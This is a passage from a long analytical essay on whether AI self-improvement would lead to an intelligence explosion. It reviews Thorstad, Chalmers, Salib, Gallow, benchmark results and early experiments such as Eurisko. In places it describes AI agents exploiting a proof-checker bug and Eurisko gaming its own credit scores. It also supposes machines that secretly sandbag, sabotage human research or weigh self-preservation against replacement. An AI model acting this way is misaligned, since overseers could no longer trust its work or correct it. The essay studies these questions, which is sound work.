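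Thorstad's strongest evidence is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than forty drugs approved by the US regulator, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. He argues that the difficulty lies in the problems themselves, so replacing human researchers with machines would not remove it. Even a small decline in productivity would compound over many rounds of self-improvement.

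The same commenter replied that progress can accelerate even when every step is harder than the last, if the supply of research grows faster than the difficulty. Suppose each doubling of AI ability takes 50% more research than the one before and also doubles the amount of research that machines do in a month. Then each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the previous one. If each doubling instead took three times as much research as the one before, it would take one and a half times as long.

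This is a good reply, and Thorstad's paper does not claim that diminishing returns settle the matter. Drug companies could not turn new drugs into new chemists, whereas an AI company can turn better AI into more AI research. The question then becomes which of two quantities grows faster, and reasoning alone can't answer it. Ord adds that recent economic models of this question mostly describe AI becoming cheaper to run, which produces more artificial researchers rather than more intelligent ones. They model what he calls a labour explosion, but not the growth of intelligence itself.

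Bottlenecks are a separate problem for the argument. If nine-tenths of a process can be made arbitrarily fast and the last tenth can't, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Thorstad sees this as a reason to expect self-improvement to slow, and it is decisive against the idea of unlimited growth. However, a tenfold speed-up counts as an intelligence explosion in the looser sense, so his own example is compatible with one.

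He also argues that intelligence rises much more slowly than the resources behind it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reserve modelling, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains.

Whether growth in intelligence looks explosive depends partly on the scale. Chess and Go programs are rated on the Elo system, in which every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten. If a program gains 400 points with each step up in computing power, its rating grows linearly while its odds grow exponentially. Chalmers anticipated this problem: for any measure on which intelligence explodes, there is another, such as a logarithmic one, on which it does not. He wanted to admit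 only measures that match our intuitive sense of intelligence, but intuition is little help in judging how much more intelligent one superhuman system is than another. A better approach is to measure what the systems can do and how long they take to do it.

Thorstad's point about physical limits is that transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom, so chips cannot keep shrinking. Chalmers agrees that physics limits both speed and intelligence, but thinks human brains are probably nowhere near those limits. A limit far above human level would eventually end the growth, but machines would still end up far ahead of people.

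Thorstad's most convincing point is that the proportionality thesis has little direct support. Chalmers defended the thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. He wrote that a relatively small difference in design ability led to a large difference in results, because Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but still unable to design what he did. The example is therefore weak evidence about the fiftieth round of improvement, or about whether intelligence is the ability that matters.

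Defenders have since tried to defend a weaker claim. *Rebooting the singularity*, an academic defence of the idea, separates a weak version from a strong one. It argues that objections to the weak version are much less compelling, and that this version is nearly as worrying for safety. Similarly, one commenter on the summary argued that people would lose control of their future once they were no longer the most intelligent agents, however far the machines went afterwards. That may not follow, since a machine 21% better than its makers at design would not obviously be able to overpower them. But self-improvement could fall far short of Thorstad's target and still change the world a great deal.

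### What the argument can establish alone

The argument gives good reason to think that AI progress would continue past human level. By the time people build a human-level machine, they will have made a long run of successful improvements. For progress to stop there, improvements would have to run out just as the number of capable designers rose sharply. That could happen if human ability were close to some limit. Otherwise, even the fading series in the table ends above where it began. Thorstad's objections all concern later growth, so they don't count against this conclusion.

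The argument makes a weaker case that machines would do the improving. Good's premises establish that a sufficiently able machine could design its successor, but not that the factories and computing power would be available or that the decision to go ahead would be made. In 1962 Good worried that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself with a better one, and proposed letting it enlarge itself instead. Only measurement can show whether machines or people do the improving, and the answer may vary by task.

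The premises do not imply acceleration, which depends on how large each gain is, how much effort it takes and how long each round lasts. One can tell a plausible story for almost any combination of these. Yudkowsky, who has argued for an intelligence explosion since the 1990s, treats acceleration in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* as a question about the returns from using intelligence to improve intelligence, and calls that question "an open problem".

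## Is human-level ability a natural place to stop?

Machines would stop at human level only if something prevented them from going further. Human brains might be close to the limit for any thinking system, or machines that learn from people might be unable to surpass them. The way brains are built is strong evidence against the first possibility. The second is a more serious concern, because today's leading systems start by learning from human writing.

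### What limits a human brain

Much of what limits a brain comes from the body around it. A baby's head has to pass through its mother's pelvis, and the skull restricts how large the brain can grow. An adult brain runs on roughly 20 watts, about a fifth of the energy the body uses at rest. Neurons rarely fire more than a few hundred times a second, while an ordinary processor's clock ticks billions of times, though this overstates the difference because billions of neurons work at once and a single tick does very little. But people can't replace their neurons with faster ones, and most of what a person learns over a lifetime is lost when they die.

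Engineers do not have to work within these limits. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by MIRI, a research institute he co-founded, Yudkowsky notes that natural selection never built animals with steel bones or wheels, because no series of small, useful changes leads to them. Human engineers, however, build skyscrapers and cars. He also argues that we can learn little about what is possible from the differences between people, since all human brains share the same basic design. Similarly, the inability of even the cleverest chimpanzees to build rockets was no evidence that humans couldn't reach the Moon.

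*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, lists six advantages of software that grow as computers improve. Software can take in several books in seconds, think faster or along more lines at once, and hold far more in working memory. It can move to better hardware, its operators can copy it exactly, and the copies can share what they learn directly. A law firm that wants a hundred more experts in an obscure branch of tax law has to train them for years, but with software it could train one and make ninety-nine copies.

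Brains may have advantages too. Analogue signals could in principle use less energy than digital ones. Genewein and colleagues also mention N. Lawrence's argument that people form deep, compact models of the world because they communicate so slowly, and that machines with faster connections may never need to. They still think AI probably won't level off around human level, at least counting what large groups of AI systems can do together, which leaves open whether a single system might.

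### What happened in chess and Go

Machines have already crossed the whole range of human ability in some activities. Chess ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to 2882, the highest any person has reached. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), computers took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman level, then roughly 11 more to reach the best performance then recorded. In Go, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) found that the same progress took over 30 years, ending in 2017, and that programs were still improving in 2020. In image classification, AI Impacts (2020) found that computers took only three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one.

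Chess programs kept improving after they caught up with the best human players. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, a forum post, tracks the top program on a Swedish rating list from 1984, when that year's leader had 1631 points and ran on a 4 MHz chip. Shredder 9 passed the best humans in 2005, and stronger programs have followed. Human play has improved too, because the top players now learn from the programs.

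These histories are good evidence that progress can continue past human level, but they don't show that machines would drive it, because programmers and chip makers did nearly all of this work. Machines moved through the human range slowly in chess and Go, which also makes it less likely that they would pass through it overnight in every field.

Go then offered a more direct test of whether machines need to learn from people. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned from records of human games. Less than two years later, its successor AlphaGo Zero learned from scratch by playing against itself, and after three days was far better than any human. AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

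AlphaZero's neural network takes a position as input and outputs promising moves and an estimate of who is winning. Before each move, the program uses these outputs to search through possible continuations, and the search usually finds something better than the network's first guess. Training then moves the network's guesses closer to the search results and its estimates closer to the actual result of the game, so the next search starts from better guesses. Distillation normally requires a stronger teacher, but here the teacher is the same network with time to search, so the program can keep producing a slightly better teacher.

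Genewein and colleagues cite AlphaZero as an example of repeated improvement running into diminishing returns, but it leveled off well above the best human players. The program was trained without human games, so there was no particular reason for its progress to stop at human strength.

Go is an unusually convenient subject, though. Its rules fit into a short program, so a computer can play millions of games without interacting with the outside world and can always determine who won. Most human work has no comparably clear way to judge the result.

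### Why systems that learn from people might level off

During pre-training, a language model learns to predict what people wrote. If most people who write about a certain puzzle get it wrong, the best prediction of the next sentence is a wrong answer. Imitation alone therefore pushes a model towards the writers' level of ability and leads it to repeat their mistakes.

A system that levels off near the people it imitates could still end up some way above human level as defined here. A model that matched the best cancer specialist, the best patent lawyer and the best bridge engineer would be well beyond any one person, even if it beat none of them in their own field.

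A deeper worry is that systems trained on human concepts may be able to recombine them but not form new ones from raw observation. Genewein and colleagues call this hypothesis, proposed by their co-author Alexander Lerchner, an "abstraction barrier". They imagine a modern model trained on just as much text, but with only the science known before Newton. They think it highly improbable that this model could work out general relativity without calculus or the idea of gravitation.

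This seems right, but hardly anyone alive in 1650 could have done it either. Humanity needed more than 250 years and a great many scientists, so the thought experiment compares one model with a civilisation. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposes a fairer test of whether a system with the information Einstein had in the early 1900s could come up with general relativity. In 2025 he said the answer was clearly no. A system that failed this test could still be as able as nearly every physicist who has ever lived.

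### Learning from answers that a computer can check

Reinforcement learning lets language models go beyond imitation. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a hard mathematics problem, and a program checks them against the correct answer and marks two as correct. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the reasoning in those two attempts more likely. After many such problems, the model might get 30 attempts in 100 right, and it will occasionally solve problems it previously failed every time, which developers can then use to train it further.

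Developers can train a model without writing out solutions for it to copy, as long as they have a way to recognise success, which is often much easier than achieving it. A proof-checking program can confirm a proof of a theorem that no mathematician has proved, so the ability of mathematicians doesn't limit the model's.

The method works only if the model already succeeds sometimes, because if all 100 attempts fail, there is nothing to reward. It also requires a reliable check, which much valuable work doesn't have. The results of a business strategy may take five years to appear and depend partly on luck. People can grade an essay or a legal argument, but training on their grades may stop helping once they can no longer tell which of two excellent answers is better.

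An unreliable check can be worse than none. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents at a simulated conference had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly among the agents, although some objected, tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott. Stronger systems will presumably be better at finding such bugs. Genewein and colleagues think a shortage of trustworthy tests could seriously slow progress beyond human level.

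The most plausible plateau is therefore partial, with machines surpassing people at tasks where a computer can check the result and staying near human level at others. AI research includes both kinds of task. A computer can measure whether a new training method reduces errors, but it can't easily measure whether a research question was worth asking.

### Chollet's objection

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, doubts that a machine could increase its intelligence by working on itself. In a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, he argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture. Children who grow up without human contact do not develop normal human abilities, and a gifted person 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read. On this view, improving only the brain is like speeding up a factory's conveyor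 belt and expecting the whole factory to produce more. Chollet also said in an interview, AI Podcast's *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, that the idea of an explosion relies on a hidden definition of intelligence.

He also cited a theorem that no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. He concluded that general intelligence does not exist, and that human intelligence is specialised in the problem of being human.

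Yudkowsky's reply to this point is convincing. The theorem covers every possible world, including ones with no patterns in them, and our world has plenty. He gives the example of predicting flips of a coin that may be biased. One can always say that the chance of heads is 73%, or one can use a rule that learns from experience:

chance of heads = (heads so far + 1) ÷ (flips so far + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the rule puts the chance of heads at 151 ÷ 227, or about 67%. If the true chance is 73%, the rule's estimate gets close to it within a couple of hundred flips. If the true chance is 7%, the estimate approaches that too, while a forecaster who always says 73% stays wrong. This makes the rule more general than the fixed forecast in a useful sense, and people may be more general than octopuses in the same sense.

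Yudkowsky's argument about culture is less convincing. He says that AlphaGo Zero took three days to pass everything humanity had learned about Go, and he sees no strong reason why a general system couldn't do the same with scientific reasoning. But AlphaGo Zero's entire environment was the game, which could be simulated on a computer, whereas a system learning how a drug affects patients has to wait for the patients to respond.

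But Chollet's argument doesn't support the stopping assumption, and he never claimed that it did. In the passages that MIRI reproduces, he expects civilisation as a whole to create superhuman AI and says that AI systems will help make their successors more capable. In another interview, AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he calls recursive self-improvement real but denies that it typically leads to an explosion, because improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. His disagreement with Yudkowsky is mainly about speed. Today's models have also absorbed a large part of human culture from text, so they are hardly brains cut off from the world.

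### An uneven crossing in 2026

Two difficult tests show how unevenly AI systems have been overtaking people. FrontierMath Tier 4, from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a set of research-level mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. When it launched in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best AI score was about 5%. After finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, Epoch AI published a corrected Tier 4 set of 43 problems in June 2026, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* by the Chinese outlet QbitAI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds this to 98%. The two scores are only roughly comparable because the problems changed, but the corrections can't explain most of the rise.

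ARC-AGI-3 tests something that people find much easier. It is a set of unfamiliar games in which the player has to discover the rules and goals without instructions (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that humans could solve every environment, while the best AI score in March was 0.5%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on the standard version (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

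The same model scored 99.9% with different scaffolding that preserved its hidden reasoning between steps. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the model's weights were the same in both runs. The lower score is better for comparing models, because every model gets the same minimal scaffolding. The higher score may be a fairer comparison with people, who remember their reasoning between moves. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation said that Astra had effectively reached human parity on the test.

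For a while, AI achievements came in almost the reverse of the order one would expect from a person. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), OpenAI said that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a question about networks that mathematicians had been asking since the 1970s. Yet on the leaderboard for one of the ARC games, no leading model had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of that game after OpenAI changed the scaffolding so that the model retained its reasoning, which suggests that part of the apparent gap in intelligence was a fault in how engineers had connected the model to the game.

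Later results are similarly mixed. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser during testing, and that a Google DeepMind robotics model sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, or about one failure in 25 attempts.

Neither FrontierMath nor ARC-AGI-3 shows any sign of a barrier at human level. But they are weaker evidence against the partial plateau, because a computer can check the answer to a mathematics problem and tell whether a player has won a game. Even people who believe in that plateau would expect machines to surpass humans on such tasks. Scores on both tests also stop at 100%, so they can't show how far beyond people a system has gone.

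### Ways past human level, and what stands in them

*From AGI to ASI* examines what could happen after machines match the typical person. It sets a much higher bar for superintelligence than Bostrom's definition does, requiring a system to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who had ten years to work on a single problem with the technology of 2010.

AI could advance beyond human level by four routes, separately or together. Developers could keep adding compute, data and bigger models. They could discover a fundamentally better method, though such a discovery is almost impossible to predict. Large numbers of human-level systems could organise themselves into something like a company or a market, with abilities that no member has alone. Or AI systems could help improve AI.

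Genewein and colleagues divide that last route into three processes with parallels in human history. Systems could improve their own code and hardware designs, much as evolution changed human genes. They could produce proofs, tools and other material for later systems to learn from, as people do through culture. They could also specialise and use the resources this saves to specialise further. Human genes change slowly, so most recent human progress has come from culture and specialisation. Machines could use all three processes, and could change their code and hardware designs far faster than human genes change.

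The report also lists seven obstacles, each with something that might overcome it:

| Obstacle | What might overcome it |
|---|---|
| Good training data runs short | Simulations and data that AI systems generate |
| Money, chips and energy cannot grow fast enough | Greater efficiency and income from AI |
| Today's kind of neural network is not sufficient | New methods, perhaps found with AI's help |
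| Research gets harder | More numerous and more capable artificial researchers |
| Systems cannot form new concepts | Learning by acting in the world; working in large groups |
| Nobody can test general ability above human level | Tests that AI helps to create |
| Governments or the public slow development down | Economic and military competition |

Most of these obstacles could halt progress at any level. Money for chips, for example, could run out when machines are half as capable as people or ten times as capable. Only the difficulty with new concepts and the difficulty with testing give a reason to expect a halt near human level, and both arise because machines depend on people as teachers or examiners.

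Genewein and colleagues argue that if individual systems do get stuck at human level, AI could still advance by running more of them. They estimate that effective compute, the amount of hardware combined with the efficiency of the software, grows about tenfold a year. Cheaper hardware contributes a factor of about 1.5, rising investment 2.5 and better algorithms 3, which multiply to roughly 11. At tenfold growth, a company that could run 10,000 human-level systems today could run 10 million in three years.

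More workers don't automatically make a cleverer group. Yudkowsky recalls a chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves in an online forum with help from four chess masters. He uses it to argue that people combine their abilities badly because speech is so slow. AI systems could communicate much faster, but the game is still a reason to doubt that many weaker systems would add up to one stronger system. Copies of the same model may also share blind spots, and Genewein and colleagues treat the benefits of groups of near-identical systems as an open question.

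The number of machines would still matter for work that can be split up, such as searching a million lines of code for errors. Even if investment stopped growing, Genewein and colleagues expect the computing cost of a given AI task to fall at least fourfold a year. If that lasted, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. In a war that began with equal sides, machines could still come to outnumber people a thousand to one without becoming any smarter, provided that people or machines kept building the chips.

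## Would a capable machine have reason to improve itself?

A machine that can improve itself will do so only if it has a reason to or if somebody tells it to. The best-known argument that it would have a reason comes from the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would tend to study their own workings and improve themselves unless someone deliberately counteracted the tendency.

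Omohundro called these tendencies "drives". In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) makes much the same argument but finds the word misleading, because it suggests an inner urge. People fill in their tax returns because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of many other things they want, not because they have a drive to do it. A machine could likewise pursue self-improvement without valuing it for its own sake.

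Take a system whose only goal is to discover new antibiotics. The argument runs as follows:

1. The system chooses actions by how much it expects them to advance its goal.
2. A more able version of the system would discover more antibiotics.
3. The system knows this and has some way to make itself more able.
4. The expected gain is larger than the cost and the risk.
5. So the system improves itself.

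The reasoning stays the same if we replace antibiotics with paperclips or digits of pi. Bostrom argues that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate ones, because those help with almost any goal. He calls this *instrumental convergence*. These intermediate goals include greater intelligence and better technology, by which he means more efficient ways of turning resources into results. If he is right, capable machines would have a reason to improve the technology around them as well as themselves.

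The argument does not require machines to have feelings, but each of its first four steps can fail. Step 1 doesn't apply in the relevant sense to a chess program, which picks strong moves but makes no plans outside the game. Step 3 fails for a system that knows nothing about how it works. Most of the dispute is about step 4.

### When improvement is not worth the trouble

Some goals require no more ability than the system already has. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines a machine whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Any time it spent improving itself would delay the delivery.

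Bostrom points out that a modest goal doesn't guarantee modest behaviour. A machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep acquiring resources to recheck the count. But the argument holds only if the extra checking uses up nothing that matters to the machine's goal. Time matters to the milk machine's goal, so that machine has a reason to stop checking.

Improvement can also take more resources than it is worth. Bostrom notes that an agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own, especially if intelligence takes up time or storage. He gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. He expects the reason for self-improvement to be strongest in the special case where an agent's goals have almost no upper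 limit and it could become the first superintelligence.

Gallow thinks the usual argument confuses the claim that something is valuable to have with the claim that it is rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help most people get what they want, but few people try to become billionaires, because the attempt would take too much time and would probably fail.

Gallow then tests instrumental convergence mathematically, using an imaginary superintelligence called Sia. We know nothing about Sia's desires, so Gallow treats them as a random draw from all possible desires. Sia rates each act by its expected value:

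expected value = sum over all outcomes of (desire for the outcome × its probability given the act)

Given any two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. With three or more, Sia is slightly biased towards acts with predictable results. Suppose one act has a certain outcome and another has four equally likely outcomes. The value of the certain act depends on one random draw, while the value of the uncertain act is the average of four draws, which is usually less extreme. The certain act is therefore more likely to be the best option, and also more likely to be the worst. In one of Gallow's illustrations, Sia's chances of choosing each of three acts are 38%, 33% and 29%.

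Sia cannot predict the results of becoming more intelligent, because it cannot know what it will choose to do afterwards. Gallow concludes that random desires give us, if anything, a slight reason to expect less self-improvement. Gallow also finds that Sia tends to prefer acts that leave it more choices later. This may favor self-improvement, since a more able machine can usually do more things. However, Gallow warns that this preference is not the same as a tendency to seek power or survival.

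The weak point in this critique is its assumption that the machine's desires are drawn at random. Companies train AI systems to do work that people will pay for, such as fixing software or designing drugs, and greater ability helps with nearly all of it. Gallow accepts this concern as fair but sets it aside to test the argument on the assumption that we know nothing about the machine's desires. His critique is a good objection to the claim that *any* intelligent machine would probably improve itself, but we learn much less from it about machines that companies have trained to do difficult, open-ended jobs.

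*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes a similar position on power, which is closely related to ability. It finds some truth in instrumental convergence but doubts that it predicts much, because we often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power until we know what the agent wants. The prediction is more useful for agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, which resembles Bostrom's special case. It also matters how strongly an agent wants power. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, broadly sympathetic to such doubts, observe that a state can seek power without obliterating all its competitors. Similarly, a machine could have some reason to improve itself but stronger reasons to continue its work.

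### A successor with different goals

Gallow confirms one item on Bostrom's list, a tendency for agents to keep their present desires. Suppose Sia will later choose between two prizes. It will take the one it now prefers if it keeps its desires, but may take the other if it changes them.

This creates a problem for self-improvement, because an improved machine may not have the same goals. *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014) compares this to a brain implant that would raise your IQ but also make you want to kill your loved ones. Hardly anyone would accept the implant.

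The law professor Peter Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that machines would avoid improving themselves. People worry about *alignment*, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Salib argues that a machine building a more capable successor has the same problem and is not much better placed to solve it.

A machine could give its successor a copy of its own goal. But if the goal is "maximise the paperclips that I make", the successor would be a more capable competitor for the same metal. The machine could instead train the successor with the same reward rule that its developers used on it. Salib thinks this fails too, because systems often learn goals that differ from the rule used to train them.

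He describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI to open locked chests in a virtual world. Each chest took one key, and the AI earned rewards only for opening chests. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The researchers then put the AI in a world with twice as many keys as chests. It still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half were useless.

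A paperclip machine might similarly have learned to value bending metal. A successor trained with the same rule might discover that casting paperclips is more efficient and learn to value casting. The successor would make more paperclips, but the first machine, which never cared about paperclips as such, would regard it as a failure. The first machine cannot simply copy its real goals into the successor, because they are spread over billions of weights that nobody knows how to interpret.

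A machine that changes its own weights instead of building a second machine faces the same risk. In an online reply to readers, Salib adds that if a change shifted the machine's goals, the new version would not want to change back.

Some improvements avoid most of this risk. Salib accepts that faster hardware is a fairly safe kind of self-improvement, but he thinks it might require a chip factory, which people would probably notice. A machine could avoid needing a factory by renting more computers. It could also rewrite slow code to give the same answers using less computation, or build itself better scaffolding, without changing the weights that hold its goals. Salib's argument is much stronger against further training than against these changes.

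### How much risk is worth taking?

The risk doesn't have to be zero for improvement to make sense. Suppose a machine has a 0.6 chance of achieving its goal, and a successor with the same goal would have a 0.9 chance. With probability *q*, however, the successor pursues something else and the original goal fails. Building the successor pays if

0.9 × (1 − *q*) > 0.6

so *q* has to be below one third. At a *q* of 0.2, the machine's chance of getting what it wants rises to 0.72. At 0.4, it falls to 0.54, and the machine would do better to stay as it is.

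The general rule is that *q* must be below 1 minus the machine's present chance divided by the successor's chance:

| Machine's chance now | Successor's chance if it keeps the goal | Improvement pays if *q* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 89% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 44% |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 33% |
| 0.85 | 0.9 | 6% |

A machine that is likely to fail can therefore accept a very high risk, while one that is already likely to succeed has little to gain. Delay lowers the acceptable risk. If building the successor takes so long that its chance of success drops from 0.9 to 0.8, a machine that starts at 0.6 should go ahead only if *q* is below 25%. Without the delay, the same machine could accept a *q* of up to 50% if it had a fallback that left it a 0.3 chance of success after its successor went astray.

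The risk also accumulates. Chalmers suggested that machines might need about a hundred rounds of improvement to reach superintelligence. If each round has a 1% chance of changing the goal, the original goal has about a 37% chance of surviving all hundred. A machine that already has a 60% chance of achieving its goal would therefore do better to refuse the full hundred rounds, even if the final machine were certain to achieve whatever goal it had. It might still go through the first few rounds and then stop.

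*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* challenges the assumption that a rational machine would protect its goals. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the steps that serve the goals it has. An agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it isn't neglecting any goal of its own. If this is right, Salib's machines lose much of their reason to refuse to improve themselves. But a machine that chooses by predicting results would still give a low score to a future in which nobody pursues its present goal, so it would tend to avoid that future whether or not rationality requires it to.

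### Trusting a stronger reasoner

Estimating *q* is difficult because the machine has to judge a mind more capable than its own. It can't check all of the successor's decisions in advance, and if it could work them out for itself, it would have much less need for a successor. A weak chess player can be sure that a grandmaster will win without predicting any of the moves, but only if they know the grandmaster is trying to win.

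In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff examined whether a machine could prove that its successor would be safe. They considered a machine that takes an action only if it can prove, from a fixed set of axioms, that the action is safe. It wants to build a faster successor that uses the same axioms and follows the same rule. It doesn't know what the successor will do, but it knows that the successor will have proved each action safe. To approve the successor, it then only has to show that whatever these axioms prove safe really is safe.

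Under Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, a consistent set of axioms can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" only for statements it can already prove. Axioms that could prove all their own proofs reliable would also prove falsehoods. The machine therefore can't certify a successor that reasons exactly as it does, let alone one that reasons better. It could certify a successor with weaker axioms, but each later successor would need weaker axioms still.

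*Tiling Agents*, a short online guide, calls this inability to form trust the *Löbian obstacle*. "Tiling" refers to agents that create similar or slightly better versions of themselves in a repeating pattern.

The obstacle is less of a barrier than it sounds, because it rules out only one kind of certainty. Today's AI systems do not choose their actions by proving theorems, and people trust surgeons and calculators because of their track records. A machine could likewise test its successor on thousands of tasks and accept a small remaining risk. Such tests are less reassuring if the successor can tell a test from real use, which is already a problem for human developers testing their own models.

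### Would machines choose to stop at human level?

Salib's argument leads him to predict that progress would level off for a time at roughly human ability, "at least if the AIs have any say", which is close to the stopping assumption. He considers three abilities: improving AI, recognising that an improved AI might be dangerous to its maker, and aligning the improved AI. He expects the easiest to appear first. Most people can understand the danger, only a few can improve on the best AI systems, and nobody has solved alignment. A machine of roughly human ability would therefore recognise the danger before it could remove it.

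He also considers which orders of gaining abilities would lead machines to improve themselves without pausing. In several, machines solve alignment before they can improve AI. That would be likely only if alignment were the easier problem. But people can already improve AI, so if alignment were easier, they should be about to solve it too.

Salib's prediction depends on abilities rising together, so that a machine good enough to do AI research is also good enough to see the threat to its goals. He supports this assumption with the steady progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4, where each model was better at many tasks and worse at few or none. The assumption is less convincing for later systems, whose abilities are uneven, because a system could be excellent at improving training code but poor at thinking about its own future.

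The prediction also requires machines with goals stable enough to be worth protecting. A system that only carries out each task it receives has no long-term goal that a successor could undermine, so it has neither Omohundro's reason to improve itself nor Salib's reason to refuse. Salib reports that GPT-4 could readily explain why one AI might fear another, but this does not show that it would act to avoid the danger.

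Even machines that wanted to stop might struggle to if each feared that the others would continue. Salib thinks they could cooperate better than people do, for example by showing one another their code. They might also sabotage human research by corrupting data or adding bugs to programs. They would have a further motive to do this because people tend to stop running old models once they have better ones.

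### Improvement without a motive

People can supply the motive instead. Salib acknowledges that they may push AI past human level without waiting for machines to want it, and he notes that leading American companies justify continuing by saying that competitors in China would not stop. Developers already direct AI systems to write code and run experiments for the next generation. The systems can do this without wanting progress, just as an optimising compiler can speed up its own code without wanting to.

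Salib deliberately excludes from his argument the case where people improve AI using AI tools that have no awareness of their own situation. He calls this a serious danger but doesn't count it as self-improvement, because the tools are not pursuing goals of their own. That limit is reasonable in a paper about what machines would want, but it leaves out the most likely way for AI to advance beyond human level.

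A machine's goals could still affect how well it does the work. If a model openly refused to help with AI research, its developers would probably retrain it or use another model, so over time companies would end up with models that cooperate. Secret resistance, such as doing poor work on purpose, would be harder to deal with. Poor work would be difficult to hide where a computer can measure the result, such as the error rate of a new training method, but easier to hide when the model is advising on which research idea to pursue.

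Competition between developers also weakens the machine's reason to refuse, because refusing does less to protect its goal if it is likely to be replaced anyway. Suppose the machine with a 0.6 chance of success learns that its developers will probably replace it next year, which cuts its chance to 0.2. It should now be willing to build a successor of its own if *q* is below 78%.

The opposite danger is that a machine improves itself without being asked. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs will probably improve themselves once they can, but not necessarily in ways that people would like. A serial killer who becomes more intelligent does not necessarily become kinder. An intermediate case is an AI that improves itself to carry out an instruction that doesn't mention self-improvement. If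 a company tells an AI agent to halve the cost of answering customers' questions, the agent might rewrite its own tools to do it, without needing any lasting wish to improve.

Machines at war with people would get no such instructions, so their own reasons to improve would matter most, and these would be strongest if the machines were losing. Suppose the next generation would win nine times in ten if it kept the same goal. By the figures in the table, machines with a one-in-ten chance of winning should then accept a risk of up to 89% that their successors will pursue a different goal, and machines with an even chance should accept up to 44%. Only machines that had nearly won might sensibly leave their designs alone. In an evenly matched war like the thousand-year one in *Battlestar Galactica*, the machines would still have good reason to keep improving.

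## What have self-improving programs achieved in experiments?

Researchers have been telling programs to improve themselves for more than forty years, so the results do not depend on what a machine would want. It helps to ask three questions about each program:

1. Did it change itself?
2. Did the change make it better at its task?
3. Did it become better at making further changes?

An agent that fixes software bugs might also be able to edit its own code, including the tool it uses to search through files. If it fixes more bugs after rewriting that tool, it has improved itself, but it might still be no better than before at finding changes to make. To test this, experimenters would have to give the old and new versions the same program to improve, with the same number of attempts, and compare the results. Self-improvement is recursive only if the new version does better on this test, which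 few experimenters have run.

### Early attempts

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, built a program called Eurisko in the late 1970s and early 1980s. It followed rules of thumb, such as looking at extreme cases of anything that had proved useful. An earlier program of Lenat's had run out of interesting discoveries, partly because its rules never changed. Eurisko stored its rules in the same form as everything else it worked on, so it could apply them to one another and produce new ones. In 1981 it helped Lenat design a fleet that won a national tournament of the space-battle game *Traveller*. He won again in 1982, after the organisers changed the tournament's rules.

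Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit for the victories because he had sifted the program's results between runs. The victories are good evidence that Eurisko could help design fleets, but weak evidence that it got better at writing rules. One of its new rules earned a very high score by adding its own name to the list of rules credited with discoveries that other rules had made.

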